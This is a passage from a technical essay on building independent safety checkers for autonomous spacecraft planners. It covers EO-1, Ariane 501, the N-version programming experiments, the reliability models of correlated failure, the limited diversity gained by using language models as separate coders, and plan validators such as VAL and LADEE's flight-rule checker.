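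A check generated from the model repeats any error in it, so agreement between the two is no evidence that the model is right. If "closed" were wrong, CASPER would schedule the calibration with the cover closed, and SCL would confirm that it was closed. SCL would also reject a correct plan with the cover open. A reader could spot the error only because somebody also wrote the condition in English.

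### Checks that did not come from the model

The EO-1 team could also draw on the mission's history, because people had been commanding the satellite for about three years. The team gave CASPER past observation requests and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If CASPER put two commands in a different order, for example, the modellers might have overlooked a constraint. This method can uncover rules that experienced operators follow but never wrote down, though only for situations that have already come up.

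The team's test simulator checked the timing, states and resources of activities against the constraints in CASPER's own model. The team therefore developed a second program, the safety monitor, without knowledge of the CASPER or SCL models. It read the actual commands the software issued and looked only for violations of safety and operations constraints. The team treated each violation as a high-priority defect.

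The safety monitor represented constraints as state machines, which consist of a set of states and the events that cause a change from one to another. A simple state machine for the 19-minute rule would have three states:

- **Off.** A turn-on command starts a clock and moves the machine to "on".
- **On.** A turn-off command moves it back to "off". If the clock passes 19 minutes first, the machine moves to "violation".
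- **Violation.** The monitor reports a defect.

This design would catch a script that adds a four-minute wait, because the monitor reads the commands after the script has run. It would also catch a modeller's failure to apply the limit to calibrations, because the monitor starts timing at any turn-on command, whatever the activity.

The monitor was only partly independent. Its developers had not seen the models, but they worked from constraints from the safety and model reviews, which had also shaped the models. If the reviewers missed a hazard, it could be missing from CASPER, SCL and the monitor. The monitor was also a testing tool, and in flight EO-1 relied on SCL's checks and the fault protection.

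On its most realistic testbeds, the team used a simulator called Virtual Satellite, whose developers built it independently of the autonomy software. It modelled the spacecraft one subsystem at a time, including some states and resources that were in neither CASPER nor SCL. A simulator like this can reveal a problem that nobody has written a rule for. For example, if a sequence uses too much power, an engineer can see the simulated battery run down.

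A simulator still depends on what its builders know. The testbeds had no real instruments, so Virtual Satellite simulated their responses. JPL reports that the instruments received the command to start collecting data several seconds later in flight than in the ground tests. The delay was significant for an image that took only eight seconds, and the team changed SCL to send the command earlier.

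#### How much the team tested

The team described each test with 36 parameters, such as the state of Hyperion's cover and the number of observations. Even two values per parameter would give more than 68 billion combinations (2³⁶), and a single test took a few hours. As on Deep Space 1, the testers started from a normal scenario and varied it. They drew most values from a normal distribution around the expected one, with about 95 percent inside the acceptable range, and made other test sets that favoured extreme values. They could also have the simulator change the spacecraft's state during a run without a command.

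Each test case covered seven days of operations. In the first six months, the automated tests simulated more than six years of operations. A new version of the software had to complete, without an identified failure, a year of simulated operations on ordinary workstations, a month on computers with the flight operating system and a week on the flight testbeds.

Even six simulated years with no violation of CASPER's constraints could not show that the constraints were right. To check that, the team needed the safety monitor, or a person who compared the results with something other than the model.

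### Two identical channels on Ariane 501

The standard example of two safeguards failing together is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems to measure its orientation and movement, one active and the other running alongside as a backup. Both had the same hardware and software.

The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened about 37 seconds into the flight:

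1. Each unit calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and tried to convert it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767.
2. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster early in its flight. The number was too large, and the conversion failed.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The backup did so first, and the active unit followed within 72 milliseconds.
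4. The main computer could not switch to the backup. It interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.
5. The rocket veered sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

The calculation was no longer needed, because it produced useful results only before lift-off. Ariane 4's developers had a reason to let it run for a while afterwards, and Ariane 5's developers kept this feature.

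Ariane's backup unit would have protected well against a random hardware failure, such as a broken circuit in the other unit. It couldn't protect against a design error, because both units ran the same code on nearly the same inputs. Similarly, a checker that uses the planner's model can catch faults in the planner's code, but it can't catch errors in the model because it shares them.

Different code might not have saved Ariane 5 either. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, partly because they believed each was physically limited or had a large safety margin, and partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. A second team might have happened to protect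 all seven, but it would not have learned from the specification that the variable that failed needed protection.

According to the Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated signals for the real trajectory would have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one. The simulations of the complete flight used software in place of both units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

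The Inquiry Board also criticised the attitude that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault. It preferred to assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. On that view, a mission should not drop its checker without evidence that both the planner's code and its model are correct, even if the planner is supposed to be correct by construction.

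### Independence in safety standards

Engineers in other industries have dealt with this problem for decades, and their standards expect them to demonstrate independence. ARP4761, a set of guidelines for assessing the safety of civil aircraft systems, includes a common-cause analysis. If a safety case relies on two systems not failing together, analysts look for anything that could make both fail. They consider whether the systems are in the same part of the aircraft, whether an outside event such as a fire or bird strike could disable both, and whether the systems share a design, software or maintenance error.

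IEC 61511 applies to chemical plants and other process plants. There, a control system might keep the level in a tank steady, while a separate safety system closes the inlet valve if the level gets too high. The standard requires designers to assess whether a common cause could defeat several protection layers, or a protection layer and the control system. For example, if both systems use the same level sensor, a stuck sensor could disable both.

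Neither standard covers spacecraft commands, but CASPER is like the plant's control system, and a checker is like its safety system. A constraint file that both programs read would then deserve the same suspicion as a sensor shared by the control and safety systems.

### Flawed requirements and diverse analysis

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, has a more basic objection to relying on diverse code. She argues that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the software correctly follows an unsafe specification. Ten teams working from the same unsafe specification can all write programs that are wrong in the same way. Ariane 501 supports her point, since its inertial units shut down as their specification required.

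This is a strong objection to coding the checker from the same flight rules as the planner. If the written rule omits Hyperion's cooling time, the checker will omit it too, however many programmers work on it.

But engineers can also use diverse methods to find the requirements. One group can start from the flight rules and ask how to encode them, while another starts from the instrument and asks what could destroy it. EO-1's subsystem specialists took something like the second approach when they studied the new software's commands and listed possible harms. Leveson's own hazard analysis method, STPA, also starts from the losses that engineers want to prevent. Engineers can therefore accept most of her argument and introduce diversity earlier, when they identify the requirements.

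This does not make the two analyses fully independent. Both groups may have learned about Hyperion from the same engineers, and there may be only one thermal analysis for them to read. Doing this also takes experts' time, which is a good reason to concentrate on the hazards that could do lasting damage.

The checker can also lose its independence after the analysis is finished. Suppose the hazard analysts choose a limit of 17 minutes and the planner's model uses 19. The checker will reject some of the planner's plans, and the easiest way to stop the rejections is to change the checker's limit to 19. If the team settles every disagreement this way, the checker will eventually contain the planner's rules, even though separate people wrote it. Before changing either number, someone should check the thermal analysis to find out why they differ.

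## Estimating how much a second check adds

Suppose tests suggest that a planner releases one unsafe plan in every thousand, and that a checker misses one in every thousand errors that engineers plant for it to find. It is tempting to multiply these figures and expect one unsafe plan in a million to get past both. The correct calculation is

P(planner errs) × P(checker misses the error, given that the planner made it).

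Planted errors can give a misleading value for the second factor, because the planner's own errors may differ in kind. If the planner's errors were all common-mode, such as those caused by a wrong limit in a shared file, the checker would miss them all. The second factor would then be 1, and the mission would still get one unsafe plan in a thousand. Most of the work in estimating a checker's value is finding where this factor lies between one in a thousand and one.

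### The experiment with 27 programs

Engineers once hoped that developing programs separately would justify multiplying their failure probabilities. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that several fail on the same input is tiny. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

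Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read radar points, evaluated 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and had 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs.

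Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from that program's. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

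Some coincident failures would happen even if the versions failed independently. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all versions. The chance that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, P is about 0.000127, so we would expect about 127 coincident failures in a million tests, which is about a tenth of the number observed.

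To test whether this could be luck, Knight and Leveson divided the excess by the standard deviation that independence predicts:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the 1,255 coincident failures and n is the million tests. They got z = 100.51. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

A planner and a checker form a pair, so the relevant figure is how often two versions fail together. These counts imply that a single version failed on about 702 inputs in a million on average, and two versions picked at random failed together on about 13. If the versions had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 0.4. Adding a second version was therefore very useful, cutting failures by a factor of more than 50, but independence would have cut them by a factor of nearly 2,000.

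The shared faults were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all appeared at both universities, so working at different universities did not prevent them. Experience did not prevent shared faults either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at JPL, shared several with other students.

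### What the critics said

Supporters of N-version programming objected, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and Lyu had run their own experiment at UCLA, with six versions of a program in six languages. They found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance, and took this as a different result from Knight and Leveson's. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted faults, whereas independence is a property of failures, and two programs can fail on the same input because of dissimilar faults. The published UCLA papers contain no test of independence.

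The critics also called the programming casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. The failure rates support Knight and Leveson on this point. Their versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. The students had also tested their own programs before the acceptance tests.

Avizienis and Lyu argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment was smaller than UCLA's and had less potential for diversity, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because they had left out all advice on how to solve the problem. UCLA's specification prescribed the algorithms, which would tend to make the versions more alike.

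Joseph objected to the definition of failure. If two versions give different wrong answers, they do not outvote a correct one, so he thought that only similar errors should count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job. This dispute matters less for a checker, which does not compare answers with the planner. An unsafe plan gets through whenever the checker passes it, even if the two programs made different errors.

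The best reply to the critics came from a NASA-led group that included Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The critics were still right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor model of an aerospace project. Knight and Leveson themselves had said that their result might not extend to other programs and did not show that N-version programming was useless.

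### Why separate programmers fail together

Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, had already published a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine everyone who could write a program to a given specification. Let θ(x) be the fraction of these people whose program would fail on input x. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on x, so it measures how hard x is.

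The result takes four steps:

1. On a particular input x, one version fails with probability θ(x).
2. If two programmers work separately, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
3. The input is random too. Averaged over all the inputs the software will meet, one version fails with probability E[θ], and both fail together with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

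E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure probabilities. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even programmers working independently will write programs that fail together more often than this product implies. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

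For example, suppose engineers test two separately written Hyperion checkers, and 1 percent of the test sequences leave the instrument on too long across midnight. Some programmers will subtract one time of day from another. A session from 23:50 to 00:20 lasts 30 minutes, but the subtraction gives minus 23 hours and 30 minutes, which is comfortably below 19 minutes, and the checker passes it. Say that 1 percent of programmers would make this mistake and that nobody makes any other. Then θ is 0.01 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest:

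- One checker fails with probability E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴.
- Both fail together with probability E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶.
- Multiplying their failure probabilities would give 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Joint failure is 100 times as likely as the multiplication suggests, although the second checker still removes 99 percent of the failures.

A second check can remove far fewer failures than it would if the two checks failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, two of which make most of the programs that teams might write fail. One version fails with probability 0.0058. Both versions in a pair fail together with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.00003 if their failures were independent, so the second version removes only about a third of the failures.

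Making up the difference takes many more versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the majority vote must fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed with the spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable.

They also found that adding versions to a majority vote can make it less reliable if more than half of all programmers would get some inputs wrong. On an input that 60 percent of them would get wrong, a majority vote of three versions fails 64.8 percent of the time. Checkers do better on such inputs because each one can veto a plan. An unsafe plan gets past three checkers only if all three miss it, which happens 21.6 percent of the time on the same input (0.6³). Extra checkers can never let more unsafe plans through, though they may refuse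 more safe ones.

### Making the second check different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programs come from the same pool of programmers, using the same methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance of joint failure becomes

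E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

In the Hyperion example, suppose method A subtracts times of day and has the midnight problem. Method B uses a state machine with a clock that counts the seconds since the last turn-on command. Midnight doesn't affect it, but some programmers would let a repeated turn-on command restart the clock. Suppose 1 percent of programmers would do this, and repeated turn-on commands appear in a different 1 percent of the test sequences. Each method still fails with probability 10⁻⁴, but they never fail together, so the covariance is −10⁻⁸ and the pair does better than two independent methods would.

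A mission could hardly rely on this result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance from the data on the 27 programs. The covariance was negative in data from another experiment, which used planted errors, but the three call those data rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative value for a real system. Measuring the covariance would require many versions written by each method, and a mission usually has one planner and one checker.

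If two methods are equally reliable on average but tend to fail on different inputs, a pair of checkers that uses both should be more reliable than a pair that uses one of them twice. But if an unusual method produces a poor checker, adding it may be worse than using a good method a second time. These results are also averages. Voting among three of the 27 programs was about ten times as reliable as using one, but some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

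A planner and a checker should benefit from this kind of diversity because they do different jobs. A planner might make a mistake after moving an activity for the fifth time, but a checker that times Hyperion in the finished command list is no more likely to fail on that plan than on any other. The benefit disappears if the error is in a rule that both programs use.

### A simple checker that may be perfect

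In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to multiply probabilities after all. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so one could reasonably believe its design had no faults.

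Let A be a complex planner and B a simple checker. Let p_A be the probability that A produces an unsafe plan for a random input. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would pass at least one unsafe plan. An unsafe plan can get through only if A produces one and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would stop it.

Whether B is imperfect does not vary from plan to plan. It was settled when the programmers finished B, so a failure by A on a hard input does not make it any more likely. That removes the problem that Eckhardt and Lee identified, and the probabilities multiply:

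P(unsafe plan gets through) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The result is an upper limit because Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect checker catches none of the planner's errors, though it may catch some.

If the planner produces one unsafe plan in 1,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the checker is imperfect, the probability that a plan is unsafe and still passes the checker is at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. Achieving that 1 percent is much harder than building a checker that misses 1 percent of unsafe plans, because engineers must be 99 percent sure that the checker will never miss any. This is realistic only if the checker is small enough to analyse completely.

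#### What "perfect" assumes

A perfect checker would never let through a plan that violates the system's critical safety properties. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the word "correct" because software is correct only in relation to its written requirements, which are often wrong. If Hyperion actually overheats after 17 minutes, a checker with a flawless proof that it enforces the 19-minute rule is correct but not perfect.

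Their multiplication takes the critical properties as given and assumes they are the right ones. To allow for doubt about this, they add a term C, the probability that planner and checker share a fault such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that if such a fault exists, both programs fail on every input. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates, assuming no shared fault. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so half of the remaining risk comes from C. Suppose engineers then improve both programs until P_A and P_B are 10⁻⁴. Their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵.

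Spacecraft operators may find it hard to defend a value of 10⁻⁵, which is meant for a system with a thorough safety case. If they think there is one chance in 1,000 that the flight rules omit an important hazard, C is 10⁻³. The limit is then no better than the planner's own failure rate, however good the checker is. This limit is very pessimistic, because a missing rule would rarely make every plan unsafe, but it shows that once a checker is simple and well tested, further effort is better spent on the rules.

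#### When the monitor acts wrongly

Littlewood and Rushby also consider systems in which one channel operates the system and a second, the monitor, can only raise an alarm. A planner with a checker has this structure. The monitor can fail by missing a real problem or by raising a false alarm. Only the monitor can cause a false alarm, so a reliable main channel gives no protection against one. They therefore calculate this risk separately, weight it by how much harm a false alarm would do, and add it to the risk from missed problems. If false alarms are dangerous, they suggest that the chance that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as one in a million. This requirement can be less strict if testing shows that false alarms are rare.

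Their example is American Airlines Flight 903, in May 1997. The pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when several of their displays went blank. A monitor had detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered impossible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor treated the reading as a sign of a faulty data connection and reset the connection. This was what its requirements specified, so code that implemented them perfectly would still have blanked the displays.

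Making a monitor harder to trigger can cause it to miss a real problem. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

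### Ten unsafe plans

These models explain why failures coincide, but choosing between checkers also requires knowing which errors each could catch. In an invented example, a planner produces ten unsafe plans. Four come from bugs in its engine, three from flight rules miscoded in the domain model, and three from hazards nobody had written a rule for. Each checker catches 95 percent of the errors of the kinds it can detect.

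| Checker | Engine errors caught (of 4) | Miscoded rules caught (of 3) | Unwritten rules caught (of 3) | Unsafe plans that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules translated from the planner's model | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Rules coded from the written flight rules | 3.8 | 2.85 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Written flight rules, plus a hazard analysis that finds one of the three missing rules | 3.8 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 2.4 |

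The model-derived checker could have caught 95 percent of planted engine errors in a fair test. A manager who applied that figure to all ten plans would expect 0.5 plans to get through, but the actual number is 6.2.

Improving the checker that copies the model hardly helps, because six unsafe plans would still get through even if it caught every error it could detect. For this mix of errors, a checker coded independently from the written rules would let fewer through as long as it caught more than about 57 percent of the errors it could detect.

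Suppose the planner's developers prove that its engine always enforces the model, so the four engine errors disappear. The model-derived checker is then redundant, because it catches none of the six remaining unsafe plans. The checker coded from the written rules still catches 2.85 of them, so it keeps much of its value.

The 3.35 figure assumes that whoever coded the second set of rules repeated none of the modellers' mistakes. If both misread one of the three miscoded rules in the same way, 4.3 plans get through instead. The figure also depends on the mix of errors. On a mission like EO-1, where modelling errors were the most common kind in flight, engine errors might account for fewer than four in ten.

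A mission can roughly estimate how much a second check adds by sorting the planner bugs in its test records by origin and identifying those the proposed checker would have caught. This estimate will tend to be too high, because a hazard that nobody has thought of rarely appears in a bug report before launch.

### When language models write both programs

A team can now ask AI to write both the planner's domain model and the checker. Using a different language model for each would be an easy way to add diversity if the language models made different errors.

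Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, running 23 language models between them. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 versions, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million random inputs. If the versions had failed independently, about 115 such inputs would be expected (z = 29.20).

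Ron and colleagues also found that combining versions helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the groups of three never failed. But voting reduced failures by a factor of only about three, whereas the student programs' failure rate had fallen from 0.07 percent to about 0.004 percent, a factor of more than 15. The comparison is loose, because a few bad versions can dominate either average, but it gives no reason to think AI programs are more diverse than students' programs.

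Newer models will probably write fewer faulty programs, but the remaining errors may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture. If that still holds, a team that picks the two best models may get less diversity than it expects.

Tests outside programming show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people.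 That study is weaker evidence here because it included older models and forecasting differs greatly from coding flight rules.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since any model is likely to give a tempting wrong answer, just as many programmers would mishandle midnight. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate this cause from similarity between the models. It compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often they would be expected to, given their error rates and other models' answers to the same questions. A mission could use a similar comparison to choose two models that share few errors beyond those that the rules make likely for any model.

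The Colombian results also suggest that looking for disagreement among several models would work better than having them vote. On 98.4 percent of the questions, including about nine tenths of those that the majority got wrong, at least one of the 15 models was right. If several models each translated the flight rules into code, and an engineer reviewed every rule on which they disagreed, the engineer would see many errors that a vote would miss. This would take more of the engineer's time, and it would not catch a rule that every model misreads in the same way.

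Clearer rules might help more than another model. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity caused none of their students' shared faults. Before having two models code the 19-minute limit, a team should make sure the rule specifies whether it covers calibrations and how long Hyperion must cool between sessions.

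## Building a checker simpler than the planner

Even if the flight rules are clear, a mission has to trust the program that applies them. A checker can be more trustworthy than a planner because its job is easier. It only has to check the plan it receives, without searching an enormous number of possible plans for a good one.

### Why checking is easier than planning

In propositional planning, the simplest formal version of planning, the spacecraft's state is a list of facts that are each true or false, such as "the cover is open". An action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which change some of the facts. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. A list of n facts allows up to 2ⁿ states, so 30 facts can allow more than a billion.

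In the early 1990s, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and the known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case.

To check a plan, a program starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and tests the goal at the end. If the plan has L actions with at most k preconditions and effects each, this takes about L × k steps. Some small problems, such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, need plans with exponentially many moves, but a day's commands for a spacecraft make a short plan.

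Practical planners avoid most of the search by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try first. Heuristics make planners fast enough to use, but they also add code that could have bugs.

Here is a small invented plan for Hyperion, which starts switched off with its cover closed. The checker applies the 19-minute rule and EO-1's rule that the spacecraft may turn only while the covers are closed, along with some obvious preconditions.

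| Time | Command | What the checker tests | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Turn Hyperion on | Is it off? Yes | On since 10:00, cover closed |
| 10:05 | Open the cover | Is it closed? Yes | On since 10:00, cover open |
| 10:07 | Record an image | Is Hyperion on and the cover open? Yes | No change |
| 10:12 | Close the cover | Is it open? Yes | On since 10:00, cover closed |
| 10:14 | Turn the spacecraft | Is the cover closed? Yes | New orientation |
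| 10:21 | Turn Hyperion off | Has it been on for 19 minutes or less? No, for 21 | Plan rejected |

The checker doesn't have to determine why the planner scheduled the turn-off so late or how to repair the plan. Six commands can go in 720 orders, even before the planner chooses their times. Doubling the number of commands to twelve raises that to 479 million orders, but would only double the length of the checker's table.

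### Answers that come with evidence

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave this idea a precise form in 1989. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. Their checker takes P and an input x, may run P on other inputs too, and must meet two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

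In Blum's later work, a simple checker receives only an input x and a claimed answer y, and decides whether y = f(x). It must also be faster than any known program for f, by a margin that grows with the size of the input. A checker that fast has no time to recompute the answer, so it must work differently from P, the program it checks, which makes it less likely to repeat P's mistakes.

Matrix multiplication is a standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to compute. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product C = AB, a program can choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes only 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the test misses the error at most half the time. After 20 tests with new random vectors, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million.

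A certifying algorithm makes its answer easier to check by also returning a witness, which is evidence that a simple program can verify. Suppose an algorithm has to divide a set of downlinks between two antennas, and downlinks that overlap in time can't share an antenna. If a division exists, the algorithm returns it, and the checker looks for overlaps on each antenna. If none exists, the algorithm might return three downlinks that all overlap with each other. Two antennas aren't enough for those three, and the checker can confirm the overlaps without knowing how the algorithm found them.

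A checker can verify a plan by stepping through it. But when a planner reports that no plan exists, there may be no short proof to check. Mohammad Abdulaziz and Friedrich Kurz used a formally verified planning method to test a leading planner, and found that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. A plan checker is therefore much better at catching a planner's dangerous errors than wasteful ones like this.

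### VAL and a validator with a proof

Planning researchers have used separate validators for years. Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed the best known, VAL, which checked entries in the 2002 International Planning Competition. It reads a domain model, a problem and a plan, all written in the standard planning language PDDL. VAL sorts the starts and ends of the plan's actions by time. At each point it tests the preconditions, checks that simultaneous actions don't interfere, and updates the state. It also tests conditions that must hold throughout an action.

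Quantities that change continuously make it harder to keep the checker simple. Suppose a battery must stay above 60 percent charge throughout a ten-minute observation. Because the solar panels are gradually turning towards the Sun, its charge after t minutes is 80 − 10t + t² percent. The charge is 80 percent at the start and the end but 55 percent after five minutes, so a validator that tested only the two ends would accept the plan. VAL works out whether the curve crosses the limit in between, which takes more code than comparing two times.

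That code can have bugs too. In 2018, Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich presented a validator for a part of PDDL without time or continuous quantities. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, to define a valid plan and prove that their validator accepts exactly the plans that fit the definition. Abdulaziz and Lukas Koller later did the same for plans with durations, which a rule like Hyperion's would need. These proofs show that the validation algorithm is correct, but not that the domain model is.

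### LADEE's flight-rule checker

*A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft* (Kurklu and Havelund, 2020) describes the automatic checker NASA used throughout the LADEE mission, which studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust from September 2013 to April 2014. Every day, operators sent the spacecraft a sequence of commands with no loops or branches, usually tens or hundreds of commands long. Such a sequence can run in only one way, so a program can check it by reading it from top to bottom.

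The checker treated the sequence as a trace, meaning a list of events in order. It used TraceContract, a tool originally built to monitor the events that running programs produce. In one of the published examples, a device must be activated less than 30 time units after it receives power, and the trace has three commands:

1. At 100, a command powers the device. The rule stores this time and waits for an activation.
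2. At 130, the spacecraft transmits. The rule doesn't mention transmitting, so it keeps waiting.
3. At 150, a command activates the device. The difference is 50, so the checker reports a violation and lists the power and activation commands.

The checker also reports a violation if the trace ends before an event the rule still requires. This matters for Hyperion because a missing turn-off is more dangerous than a late one, and a checker that compared times only when it reached a turn-off would not detect a missing one.

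Kurklu coded 37 flight rules, and the mission actively used 31. One limited the number of commands per second, another prohibited changing a certain value while a component was in a particular mode, and others tested the results of calculations on a command's parameters. Computing time was not a concern, because even checking all 31 rules against every pair of commands in a sequence of 100 would take only about 150,000 comparisons.

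The person responsible for LADEE's command sequencing recalled that the checker found errors in "perhaps every other command sequencing cycle". This is one person's memory, with no breakdown of the errors by severity. People also programmed these sequences day by day, and a planner that enforces the rules would presumably make fewer errors. Still, the account is good evidence that a few dozen simple rules can catch real mistakes before uplink.

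The difficult part was translating the flight rules. Barringer, Havelund and colleagues write in *Checking Flight Rules with TraceContract* that missions usually keep these rules in indexed tables, with a description and a rationale for each. Kurklu had to work out which command parameters the English descriptions referred to and list by hand which activation command belonged to which device. A wrong entry in that list could make the checker wait for the wrong command, even if TraceContract itself was reliable.

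Operators also gave the checker the spacecraft's expected state at the start of the sequence. If they expected a component to be in a safe mode and it was not, the checker could pass a forbidden change. SCL on EO-1 had less of this problem because it read the spacecraft's actual state.

A typo in the published code shows how a simple rule can fail silently. The rule prohibits activating feature y while feature x is being disabled. Its separate case for sequences that list the activation first looks for a command called "dispable x", which would never arrive, so that case would never detect a violation. The listing is a generic version with the mission's details removed, so the typo may never have been in the operational checker. But a programmer could easily make the same mistake, and a test that deliberately broke the rule in both orders would find it.

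### A verifier for an observation satellite

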